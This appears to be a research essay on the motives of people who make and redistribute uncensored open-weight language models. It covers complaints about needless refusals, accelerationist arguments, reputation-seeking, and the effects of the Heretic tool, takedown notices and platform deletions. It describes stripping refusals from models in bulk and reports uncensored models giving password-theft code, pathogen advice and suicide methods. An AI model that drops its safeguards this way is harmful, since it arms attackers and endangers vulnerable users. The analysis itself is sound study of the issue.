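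The company Abliteration repeats the makers' claim that models that seldom refuse are useful, but little else of their case. It complains of "refusal theater" that blocks legitimate work, and sells to security testers, researchers and defense contractors. Its customers use a model on the company's servers, so they don't own it and have to trust another supplier. Someone who believed in ownership or shared Weidmann's distrust would want the model's weights. The company may have chosen the usefulness claim because businesses will pay for a useful model.

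In October Abliteration launched a cheaper model, days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company aimed the model at "product owners and defenders". The flaws gave defenders a reason to want help, but the company's AI could also help attackers. TechCrunch had already found that it would write code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and explain how to cultivate a dangerous pathogen. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies could sell such abilities without any regulation.

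### If mainstream models refused less

If the leading developers removed nearly all needless refusals, much of the complaint that refusals make models less useful should disappear. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA asked Google to relax the strict filters in its next Gemma model, so at least some of them would welcome a fix from a large company. One producer, who made an uncensored model to help with a novel, would have had no reason to make it.

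Even if mainstream models stopped misunderstanding requests, some people who care only about usefulness would still want models that seldom refuse. A company might decline requests for erotic fiction because it doesn't want that business. Security testers would still need answers that developers have good reason to keep from strangers. Companies could win over many of these testers by checking their identity and giving them a less restricted model, but that wouldn't suit people who work offline or don't want to give their names.

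Pluralists would gain something from a model that lectured them less, but they would still want models with values other than the developer's. Hartford's claim about ownership would hardly change, because even if a model on his computer refused only one request in a thousand, he could still say that the decision to refuse should be his.

When a developer next releases a model with very few refusals, how producers respond will help show their motives. If they mainly care about usefulness, most should leave the model alone. If they alter it anyway and say that owners should have the final word, they probably mean it, although some will do it for practice or attention.

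People could still distrust a company whose model never refused, because the company would have made that choice by itself, just as it chose the refusals, and could reverse it in the next version. Those who share Weidmann's view would have good reason to keep their own copies of the model.

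## Do accelerationists release models to speed up AI?

Two of accelerationism's main texts, from 2022 and 2023, make the case for speed without mentioning open models, and in 2026 a senior figure at OpenAI argued that open models slow AI down. Still, publishing a model's weights looks like an obvious way for an accelerationist to speed up AI, because it gives thousands of people something to build on and is hard to reverse.

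### What accelerationists believe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a joke about effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said predictions of doom had left talented friends depressed and he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". The investor Marc Andreessen, who took part, called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist".

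Accelerationists make separate claims about growth, markets and the cost of delay, and a person can accept one without the others.

The claim about growth comes in two versions. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that everything good depends on growth. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He expects people to benefit through cheaper goods and longer lives. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue from physics. They say matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, so the universe favors life, then intelligence, then ever larger civilizations. They think accelerationists should follow this "will of the universe". They have no particular loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move into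 machines.

A reader replied beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish the ecosystem. The objection is a good one, because even if nature does tend toward larger civilizations, it doesn't follow that people should want them. Andreessen avoids this problem by appealing to human welfare, but that gives him a reason to oppose any growth that hurts people more than it helps them.

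Andreessen's view of markets relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and that no central planner can collect it. Jezos and bayeslord add the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. By this reasoning, regulation that makes companies build AI in more similar ways should slow improvement, because it leaves less variation for competition to select from.

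The analogy is loose because the variants that spread are those that reproduce best, whether or not they are good for anyone else. A bad product usually hurts its maker and customers, but a model that helped someone start an epidemic would kill people who had never used it. Jezos accepted that more variety brings "more potential for downside" but thought the potential gains justified it.

The claim about delay is the most forceful. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and says that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but doesn't estimate how many people AI would save or how soon. This claim can be tested against evidence, but the test should also count deaths caused by developing AI too fast.

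### Why speed doesn't require open weights

An accelerationist can fund or work for a closed laboratory, and never release a model, without betraying any principle. Companies can grow while keeping their weights private, markets depend on people selling things, and a drug discovered with a closed model cures patients just as well. In a June 2023 essay summarized in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wanted large companies to build AI as aggressively as they could and open-source AI to spread without barriers.

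The claim about markets gives the best support for releasing weights, because people who can alter a model will produce more variety than one company would. But the manifesto also contains an argument against releasing them. Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices and describes profit as the incentive for companies to produce things. A strong free model lowers both the price of AI and the profits of the companies that would pay for the next model.

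This tension became a public argument in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it planned to publish within two weeks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that accelerationists liked them. Scientific American reported his warning that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism".

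Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models, so his view deserves some suspicion. But Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself, agreed with this part of it in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Lambert says closed companies can't charge as much when a good free model is available, which leaves them less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect these companies to be worth less, so they invest less. Lambert expects this to slow the development of the most advanced models, though not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

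Lambert also thinks that open models speed up the use of AI across the economy, because businesses can get a capable model more cheaply and adapt it to their own work. Speeding up AI can mean building stronger leading models or spreading the use of existing ones, and a release may help with one while hindering the other. The size of these effects is uncertain. Lambert estimated that the best open model was perhaps three to five months behind the best closed ones. Competition that close might push the leading companies to spend more.

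Accelerationists who mainly want stronger models might do better to publish their methods. Lambert traces one design for handling long texts, Gated Delta Networks, from its introduction in late 2024 to related versions in Kimi and Qwen models by mid-2026. Other developers could adopt the design because researchers had explained it, whereas they learn almost nothing from another compressed copy of an existing model.

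### Who has released a model for the sake of speed?

Clear cases are scarce. One of the closest comes from the conversation with Jezos and Andreessen, where a participant identified in the transcript as Amjad complained that opponents of progress were restricting information. Someone had recently leaked a model's weights through a file-sharing network, and Amjad said "that was amazing, we need more of that", because people could then start experimenting. Amjad was plainly saying that spreading weights speeds things up, but praising someone else's leak takes much less commitment than publishing a model and accepting the consequences.

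People who publish models tend to give reasons other than speeding up AI. Hartford and Weidmann, the best-known makers of uncensored models, argued mostly about control and usefulness. Lambert thinks Chinese companies first turned to open releases because they needed users, attention and feedback. If so, some of the largest suppliers of capable open models were acting out of strategy rather than accelerationism.

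Lambert worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, and he welcomes the prospect that open models will slow the leading laboratories, because society would have more time to deal with new abilities. People can evidently support open weights because they expect open release to delay the most powerful AI, so the fact that someone releases models is weak evidence of how fast they want AI to develop.

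### The Andreessen Horowitz grant

The best-documented link between accelerationism and uncensored models is financial. In August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, announced grants for open-source AI developers. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) said the grants were not investments and recipients would face no pressure to produce a financial return. They argued that AI could "save the world" and that this required a thriving open-source community. They listed "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs" among the projects they said advanced the technology.

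Hartford was one of the first recipients. He told 404 Media (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*) that the firm had paid for the computing needed to complete Dolphin, which began as an open version of Microsoft's Orca model. He said the firm had no control over the project and could decide only whether he should thank it when he released the model. The firm also planned a dinner for grant recipients, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas.

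The grant lowered the cost of releasing Dolphin but can't have given Hartford his motive, since he had published and defended uncensored models months earlier. He may have accepted the money without sharing the firm's views about speeding up AI. The firm's stated reason was progress, but it also had a commercial motive, since a venture capital firm benefits when developers create startups it could invest in and when those startups can build on free models.

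The arrangement over thanks suggests that the firm was thinking about its reputation. Bad publicity came quickly when 404 Media reported that Dolphin would describe methods of suicide if a user insisted. Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless continued its grants for open-source AI. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced a third group of grants, focused on projects that measure what leading models can do and test their limits. The firm may have become more cautious about uncensored models, or it may have found evaluation more interesting.

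### Releasing a model to make regulation impossible

Another view is that the point of publishing a model is to defeat rules that might slow AI down. Lee and colleagues found this idea among members of r/LocalLLaMA who were discussing measures such as SB 1047, a California bill with a "kill switch" requirement. Members considered such a rule incompatible with open release because a company can't switch off copies that run on other people's computers. Some thought companies were publishing weights to get ahead of legislation, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are out.

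These members were guessing at companies' motives, not describing their own, and no company had confirmed the guess. Still, Jezos had said something similar about technology in general. In his view, people who want control need things to slow down, because fast-moving technology splits into versions that nobody can supervise.

Releasing weights can defeat a law that depends on recalling them, because a government can't recall copies that people have already saved. But governments have other options that don't require finding every copy, and the US government had already considered several for Chinese models. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, officials discussed putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would have cut off access for Americans without a license. They also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security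 and accepted liability for a breach.

Like licenses that forbid harmful uses, such rules would restrain businesses far more than anonymous users, who could keep running the model. That may satisfy someone who only wants the model to stay available, but it should please an accelerationist less, because AI would spread slowly through the economy if only people willing to break the law could use the best open models.

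Releasing one model also doesn't protect later models from regulation. A government can still regulate large training runs or restrict the supply of chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the US government has already used its strongest trade and sanctions powers in this area, against conduct involving smuggled chips and fraudulent access to closed models. Someone who wants to defeat regulation by releasing weights would have to keep releasing stronger models, and only a few well-funded organizations can train them.

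Accelerationists have also tried to prevent regulation through politics. In 2026, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that those who had supported Donald Trump for this reason had badly damaged their own cause ("decel" is an accelerationist insult for someone who wants to slow AI down). If accelerationists come to think that politics isn't working, they may be more inclined to publish weights before a law passes.

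### How accelerationists would respond to costs and evidence

The leaders of Andreessen Horowitz hadn't turned against open models by the summer of 2026. Ten days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) presented Horowitz, the firm's other co-founder, as a defender of open models on grounds of security, innovation and competition. Ball's surprise at accelerationists' enthusiasm also suggests that many of them still disagreed with him.

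Legal liability for funding uncensored models would probably lead a funder like Andreessen Horowitz to put its money elsewhere. It has a reputation and other investments to protect, lawyers to consult, and many other ways to support AI. The developers might continue anyway by finding another sponsor or training smaller models.

Someone who wants to defeat regulation may do the opposite and hurry when a government announces a ban. Suppose a developer values a release at 6, counting both enjoyment and the cause, and plans to spend six months testing the model first. Releasing it then would cost 1, for a net gain of 5. Rushing it out now would cost 4, for a gain of only 2, so the developer waits. If the government announces a ban that starts in three months and carries an expected penalty of 8, waiting now means a net loss of 3. The developer publishes the untested model immediately. (The numbers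 are invented.)

Unlike a backlash, this can happen without any change in the developer's beliefs. Someone trying to make the law unenforceable has another reason to hurry, because they think each model published before the deadline weakens the law. A government could reduce the rush by giving little notice, or by applying the rule to models already online. The second option would work only on releasers the government could identify.

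An accelerationist who values speed because it saves lives should care about evidence of harm. If a year's delay would cause a million deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the delay is worth it whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out future generations, but by the same reasoning, someone who accepts Andreessen's way of counting can't dismiss a small risk of a very large disaster.

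Such a person would still be hard to persuade. Andreessen includes "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign to demoralize society, so people who agree with him may dismiss evidence from safety researchers. They may take an actual accident, or a warning from another accelerationist, more seriously. Those who believe intelligence should spread whatever happens to humanity have less reason to be swayed by either, since they may not accept that human deaths could justify slowing down.

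## How much of the work is done for reputation, service and enjoyment?

Most people who convert and copy models have never published an argument for doing it, so the main evidence of their reasons is their behavior. They take requests from strangers, keep a server running and upload the results. Programmers who gave away software in the 1990s raised a similar question about motives. One explanation is that they wanted prestige within their group, and another is that they wanted a reputation that would lead to jobs and funding.

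### Prestige from giving

Raymond (1998) argues in *Homesteading the Noosphere* that open-source programmers compete for prestige by giving away their time, energy and creativity. Its chapter *The Hacker Milieu as Gift Culture* compares three ways of organizing a society. In a command hierarchy, a central authority hands out scarce goods, and people get status from the power to coerce. In an exchange economy, they get status from controlling things that others want to use or buy. Where goods are plentiful, people gain little by coercing or trading with one another, and a gift culture can develop in which they gain status by giving things away. Examples include the public philanthropy of millionaires and the feasts at which Kwakiutl chiefs on Canada's Pacific coast gave away their wealth.

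Raymond thinks programmers have all the disk space, bandwidth and computing power they need, so they compete for the respect of their peers. Another chapter, *The Many Faces of Reputation*, adds that prestige makes it easier to get others to cooperate and can bring higher status in the ordinary economy.

The blog 250bpm objects that open source isn't a gift culture in the anthropological sense. Anthropologists usually describe gifts that put a particular person in the giver's debt. Someone who downloads a compressed model owes the uploader nothing and may never learn who uploaded it. But people can gain prestige from gifts that nobody has to reciprocate.

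The assumption of plenty is a bigger problem for AI models. In *Model Requests*, a hobbyist offers to compress other people's models but turns away any with more than 12 billion weights for lack of hardware and time. *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, a page for a different compressed format, selects requests based partly on the available computing power and the model's popularity. Redistributors also depend on Hugging Face to store what they make. Raymond's theory implies that they would find it harder to win status by giving if storage became scarce too.

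### Reputation and jobs

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, argue that first-rate programmers work unpaid on software anyone can use because good public work demonstrates their ability. Some want employers or investors to notice, and others want their peers to admire them. Lerner and Tirole treat both motives as a single "signaling incentive" because they affect behavior in much the same way. They doubt that altruism explains much, since many of the users are well-off people or Fortune 500 companies.

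The incentive to work for reputation is stronger when the right people can see the work, effort strongly affects the result, and the result reveals a lot about talent. Open-source software does well on all three. Outsiders can read each contribution and judge how hard the problem was, and no manager shares the credit. The Apache web server project named everyone who helped, even people who only reported a problem, and companies such as IBM hired many of its contributors. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their talent in open source, which probably helped them raise venture capital.

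The makers of well-known models fit this account. Hartford had already published popular uncensored models when Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant, and the commission from Venice.ai came later. A redistributor's work is a weaker signal. Scripts do much of it, so even a thousand conversions are little evidence of talent, and an employer may never connect a pseudonymous account with a job applicant. Lerner and Tirole expect documentation and technical support to attract fewer volunteers because such work does little for a reputation. Compressing someone else's model seems similar, yet 10a Labs found nearly as many redistributors of uncensored models as producers, so redistributors must have other motives.

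People may do this work simply because they enjoy it. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, feeling creative was the factor most strongly associated with long hours. Lerner and Tirole are skeptical, because programmers at a company could enjoy the same challenges and teamwork, but employees don't usually choose which problems to work on. Enjoyment probably explains more about people who alter models than about people who run the same conversion script every day.

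### What developers say about recognition

Linåker and colleagues interviewed open-model developers, who spoke freely about recognition. One from the BigScience Workshop said labs and communities release models partly "to shape the narrative" about who is doing the best work. A developer at Ant Group said companies contribute to open projects hoping the next release will name them.

Recognition also helps careers. A researcher from Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for Africa, said that other academics use and cite open work more, which matters for promotion. Some BigScience contributors later took its code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Openness helps BAAI, a Chinese research institute, recruit talented people who might otherwise prefer industry. The mix of motives probably varies by country. Earlier research on open-source programmers, cited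 in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024), found that Americans had a relatively strong interest in "geek culture", while career benefits mattered most in India and China.

Linåker and colleagues left lone hobbyists out of their sample, but they found people motivated by service. A developer at AI Singapore said that many partners contribute far more than their agreements require because "they want to do something good for the region."

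In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it "earns us respect". UTS (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) quotes a different translation, in which giving work away is "an additional honour". Liang also said that engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when other people follow their work. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* describes engineers who knew that Chinese firms had long taken open technology from abroad and who wanted to make something good enough for foreign firms to take in return.

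Respect also has commercial value for DeepSeek. Liang told the interviewer that the company lost nothing by publishing its research because its advantage lay in its staff, and a respected company can more easily hire good engineers. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses leaked minutes of an investor meeting, business customers are now DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, and Liang suggested that they could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. DeepSeek has kept releasing its models openly, as Liang promised in 2024. But open release has so far brought the company both respect and customers, so it is hard to know what it would do if it had to choose between them.

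### Attention, requests and rivalry

Hugging Face displays each model's downloads and likes, so uploaders can easily see whether anyone has noticed their work. Osborne and colleagues examined 348,181 models of all kinds and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. They also found that 89% of developers had never worked on a model with anyone else. Attention can't be what keeps people uploading if they never receive any, though many may have hoped for it. Reputation is probably a strong motive only for a small minority.

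Choksi and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that users switch to a new model as soon as it beats the previous one. Someone who converts a popular model on its release day can therefore reach a much larger audience than someone who converts it a month later. Lerner and Tirole describe a similar effect in software, where programmers prefer projects they expect other programmers to look at. Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, mostly bring credit to the people who trained or altered a model, so redistributors have to compete on speed, range and reliability.

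Some redistributors compare how many models they have. In the Hugging Face discussion *Join the force*, RichardErkhov told the owner of the account mradermacher that the two had been "competing for the amount of models" and offered the use of a server. The owner denied competing, "as it was clear I couldn't", and thought it was good that they did different things, but compared their model counts in the same reply. According to 10a Labs, RichardErkhov now belongs to "Team mradermacher", so the rivalry seems to have ended in cooperation.

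The mradermacher account takes requests from anyone. A typical request, *Quant dis one plsss* from Tralalabs, contains little more than the name of a model. By May 2026 the request page had 2,448 discussions but only 168 likes. Users may show gratitude on individual model pages instead, but most requests evidently don't bring much public credit. Other redistributors do notice the work, though. *Model Requests* sends people with larger models to mradermacher and praises the "amazing work" done there.

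In *Info*, another visitor, sin2piusc, saw that the account had 5,401 models and concluded that "there must be money involved". The owner had just explained that the account converts models when people ask. Donations could help pay for a server, but anyone can download the models for free, so money is an unlikely reason to have converted thousands of them.

### Three redistributors

10a Labs reports what share of each large redistributor's output consists of uncensored models. The three accounts with the most compressed copies choose models in very different ways.

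| Account | Uncensored copies counted | Reported share of output | How the owner chooses models |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 80% | Mainly users' requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 74% | Words related to uncensoring |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 6% | Bulk conversion of more than 26,000 models |

The reported shares of uncensored copies, 80% for mradermacher and 6% for RichardErkhov, don't fit the other numbers. RichardErkhov's 364 uncensored copies are about 1.4% of the account's 26,000 models. If mradermacher's 2,905 copies were 80% of its models, the account would have about 3,600, but sin2piusc had already counted 5,401 there when the request page was much newer. 10a Labs may have calculated the shares from only the models it collected. The two accounts once had similar numbers of repositories, so mradermacher's true share could be far below 80%, though it is probably still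 well above RichardErkhov's.

Even an accurate share would be evidence of only part of an owner's motive. The owner of mradermacher evidently doesn't object to uncensored models enough to refuse them all, but might be just as happy to convert anything else users request. 10a Labs found that mradermacher and Triangle104 copied Chinese and Western models without distinction, so neither seems to have taken sides between countries.

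The owner of Triangle104, an account that has since disappeared from Hugging Face, can't have been indifferent to whether models were censored, because the keywords picked out uncensored ones. But the owner could have chosen them out of either principle or taste.

RichardErkhov, a student developer in Cyprus, is very unlikely to have converted 26,000 models mainly to spread uncensored ones. The work may still have been principled, because someone who believes that everyone should be able to run every open model would also convert a huge number, and only a small share of them would be uncensored. The same would be true of someone trying to have the most models, which fits RichardErkhov's own remark about competing.

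The models each redistributor turned down would be more revealing. Someone who accepts uncensored models but rejects similar ordinary ones probably has a reason to prefer the uncensored ones. If a redistributor rejects both kinds only when they are too large, hardware limits are a better explanation.

### Producers who stop after one model

About 61% of the producers in the 10a Labs count published only one uncensored model, which looks more like experimentation than campaigning. Developers keep releasing new models that refuse requests, so someone determined to give the public uncensored versions would have many more to modify. A few may have meant to publish more but stopped because nobody downloaded their first model, or may have continued under another name.

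These roughly 640 producers matter less to the supply than their number suggests. They published about 640 of the original models. If all of them had been persuaded not to publish, more than four-fifths of the originals would still exist.

Producers seem more likely to continue when each model takes less work. Among people who used Heretic, which automates the job, 48.7% published only one model, compared with between 69% and 75% of those who used methods that involve further training. Heretic appeared only a few months before the count ended, so some of its users may since have published a second model, which would widen the difference. People who planned to publish many models may also have been more likely to choose Heretic, so the automation may not explain the whole difference.

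A small group of producers has shown much more commitment. MuXodious altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which suggests an attempt to cover everything available. SicariusSicariiStuff had been publishing since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic made the work easy. Such persistence could come from conviction, enjoyment, or pride in being known for the work. The sizes of the models may also reflect motives. About 41% of all the uncensored repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough for ordinary computers. Someone who wanted the public to have the most powerful unrestricted AI would prefer larger models, though few hobbyists have the hardware to alter them.

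### Can status be a principle?

Wanting status isn't a principle in itself, but people win status by doing what their community admires, and communities admire different things. *The Hacker Milieu as Gift Culture* gives the example of people who break the copy protection on software. Like open-source programmers, who publish their code, they give away their work, but they tend to share finished programs and keep their methods secret.

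People who share models also earn admiration for different things in different communities. Someone who makes a model run on a cheap computer can expect gratitude from the pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA. A free license and published training data would impress free software purists more. A group devoted to uncensored models would admire whoever produces the model that refuses least. Newcomers learn what their group thanks people for, and some come to believe in it themselves.

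Status helps to spread the other motives, and it also attracts people who never come to share them. A redistributor can supply thousands of people with uncensored models without having any opinion about free speech.

### What would stop them

In the earlier formula, people who release models for standing or enjoyment have a large private reward, m, and give little weight, w, to any cause. Extra work should therefore affect them more than a committed opponent of concentrated power. Hobbyists already turn down models that are too large for their machines. If storage became limited or expensive, redistributors would probably stop copying obscure models and keep the popular ones, which bring the most thanks per gigabyte.

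They are also likely to care what their community thinks. If the regulars on a forum began to treat copying a particular model as irresponsible, a redistributor who depended on their respect would have good reason to stop. The largest redistributors could have an outsized influence, since three accounts make about half of the compressed copies of uncensored models and others send them requests. This pressure would work less well on a producer who works alone and doesn't care about approval.

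Arguments about the far future would probably have the least effect. A redistributor who answers requests because they enjoy being useful could accept that advanced AI might one day be catastrophic and still see no connection to the small model someone just asked them for. A warning about that particular model from another redistributor whose work they admire would be much more likely to persuade them.

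## What happened when releasing models became costlier or easier?

The best-measured change made models easier to release. Until late 2025, making an uncensored model required programming skills and an understanding of how language models work internally. Weidmann's tool Heretic then made it possible with a typed command and a wait of sometimes only a few minutes. 10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterward.

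In other cases releasing models became harder, because developers sent legal notices, platforms deleted models, or payment firms pressured a site that hosted them. Nobody measured the results as carefully, but one can often see who stopped, who moved elsewhere and who kept copies.

### A tool that made the work easier

The first wave of Heretic models, in November 2025, added to the usual output and didn't replace it. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. People made about 106 more in other ways, slightly above the earlier monthly average. This is some evidence that Heretic drew in people who wouldn't otherwise have bothered. If existing producers had simply switched to a more convenient tool, the number of models made in other ways would probably have fallen, unless output was also growing for some other reason.

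The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. The second figure is also the firm's total for the whole period, so both are apparently running totals of everyone who had published an uncensored model. If so, about 29 new producers appeared each month before Heretic and about 92 each month after it. Heretic's users also made more models, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 2.1 for people who used a common form of further training.

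Heretic doesn't explain all of the growth. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout the months after its release, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and about 155 in other ways, and the 155 alone is well above the old average of 89. Heretic models would then make up 73% of the increase. The tool's contribution could be smaller than that, because some of its users would have managed with an older method. It could also be larger, because 38% of the originals have no label identifying the tool, and some of those may be Heretic models.

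Demand was already growing before Heretic. New GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth accelerating from mid-2025. 10a Labs connects this to improvements in Ollama. If that is right, application developers were also responding to lower effort. Publicity for Heretic may also have led some people to try other methods.

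10a Labs's counting method probably exaggerates the rise. The firm sorted models by publication date but searched for them only at the end of the period, so it missed any already deleted, and older models had had more time to be deleted. Many uploaders also label their work "heretic", which makes it easy to find by keyword. NPR reported a similar rise for another common label, from about 600 models on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, though the two figures don't show when the growth happened.

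These problems probably don't explain a nearly fourfold increase that began in the month Heretic models first appeared. Many people had evidently wanted to make an uncensored model, but not badly enough to learn how. In the formula used earlier, the effort of releasing (c) fell, and the newcomers were people whose reasons outweighed the new effort but not the old. The first 640 or so had published when the work was hard, and the most committed of them would probably put up with much more trouble than they face now.

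Deterrents other than effort wouldn't necessarily drive the newcomers away. Someone who wouldn't spend weeks learning to program may not mind losing an account. The effort required is also likely to stay low, because nobody can take Heretic back from the people who have it.

### Takedown notices

In March 2023, shortly after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta asked GitHub to remove the project and take action against the account's owner. Because other users had already made more than 100 copies of the project, and Meta's representative alleged that most of them infringed to the same extent as the original, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

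A single letter was therefore enough to deal with the original and 402 copies. It worked because the copies were all on GitHub, which had recorded the project each came from. The weights themselves were circulating on file-sharing networks, which GitHub did not control.

Later in 2023, Hartford was publishing uncensored models built on LLaMA. In a discussion called *Legal issue(s)* on one model's page, a participant wanted a warning about LLaMA's legal status, because the page listed the model under the open source license Apache 2.0. The participant also recommended several projects that were building openly licensed replacements, including RedPajama and OpenLLaMA. A producer who worried about Meta's lawyers could therefore keep releasing models by starting from a different base model.

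The discussion ended after what the moderators called personal attacks and "escalations outside of this thread". They said they would investigate the original report. Whatever the outcome, Hartford kept releasing models. 10a Labs attributes 1,566 Hugging Face repositories to him, counting compressed copies. The dispute lost much of its importance in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a license that allowed most commercial use.

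Copyright notices also reach redistributors. In *Legal issue(s)*, pierric, a Hugging Face staff member, told the owner of the mradermacher account that a company called Slingshot AI had complained about one of the account's repositories. Hugging Face said it had to remove access to infringing files, and that the owner could file a counter-notice if they thought the complaint was unfounded. The owner had only converted the model, but faced the same procedure as someone who had copied it directly from the company. Losing one model makes almost no difference to an account with thousands, though.

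### Deletions on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that had worried Anthropic. The version's maker, who uses the name Audnai, had advertised it as altered "for offensive cyber". Audnai stayed on the site. Stokel-Walker found in November that Audnai still offered another altered GLM-5.3, whose name left out the phrase about offensive use, and had updated one of several other models within the past few days. Audnai reported that the remaining GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

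Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed that model but left others up, including some whose makers also marketed them for attacks. If the site judges a model mainly by its advertised purpose, a producer can comply by changing the description. Such a rule would deny publicity to people who openly sell models to criminals but have little effect on anyone else. The site might become stricter now that Nvidia, which has a larger business to protect, is buying it.

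Triangle104's disappearance was a much larger loss. The account had made 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, 11% of those in the 10a Labs count, and its profile and files vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data. The firm doesn't say whether the site or the owner deleted them, or whether the owner now uses another name. It says copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many of the 936 files someone had saved.

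Whether a model survives probably depends on its popularity. The producer huihui-ai made 192 uncensored models, and others have made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, more than nine for each original. Deleting huihui-ai's account would leave nearly all of those copies online. The average across all producers is only 2.4 copies per original, so many models may have one copy or none. Some obscure models may have become unavailable when Triangle104 went, although anyone who still had the original could compress it again.

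Storage limits make releasing models harder for redistributors especially, because they often upload the same model in many formats. When Hugging Face introduced limits, some users feared that uploaders would keep only a 4-bit version of each model and drop the more accurate versions. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened. The limits did not stop uploads of uncensored models from growing, and originals and copies together reached between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Redistributors can save space by dropping the formats that few people download, so the number of files could fall while nearly every model remained available.

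### Payment firms and Civitai

Payment processors pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users had made pornography with these models without the subjects' consent. According to Slashdot, users began organizing an archive on Discord earlier that month, as soon as Civitai indicated its rules would change. Civitai then gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models, which also gave the archivists longer to copy them.

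404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models and that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Someone had also shared software there for transferring Civitai models in batches. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few users appeared to have uploaded much of the material. One mentioned the archive project in their profile. Hugging Face had not banned these users when the article was published.

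A small group can evidently preserve thousands of models without their makers' help. But the 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face were only roughly a tenth of those deleted. Some of the rest will be in private collections or on other sites, and the counts of deleted and reappeared models may not cover exactly the same models. Even so, the ban probably made most of the deleted models harder for a casual user to find.

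Language models might not survive a ban in the same way. Most of the Civitai files were small additions to an existing image generator, so they were easy to save in bulk, whereas a full language model takes up gigabytes. Some of the archivists may have believed that nobody should delete a published model, but others may just have wanted the pornography. Payment firms had influence over Civitai because it needed to take payments, but a hobbyist who gives models away has no such income to lose.

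### Weidmann's preparations for a ban

In May 2026 a firm representing Meta sent Heretic a legal notice. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of Weidmann's announcement on r/LocalLLaMA, reports that the project removed all its Llama-derived models from the accounts it controlled. Weidmann, almost certainly being sarcastic, called this "recanting" and declared a commitment to AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

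Removing the models did the project little harm, because anyone who had Heretic and Meta's original weights could make similar ones. Weidmann could therefore obey the notice without giving up anything he cared about. In the same announcement he introduced a copy of the source code on Codeberg, a German site, and promised ways to obtain Heretic models that wouldn't depend on any single provider.

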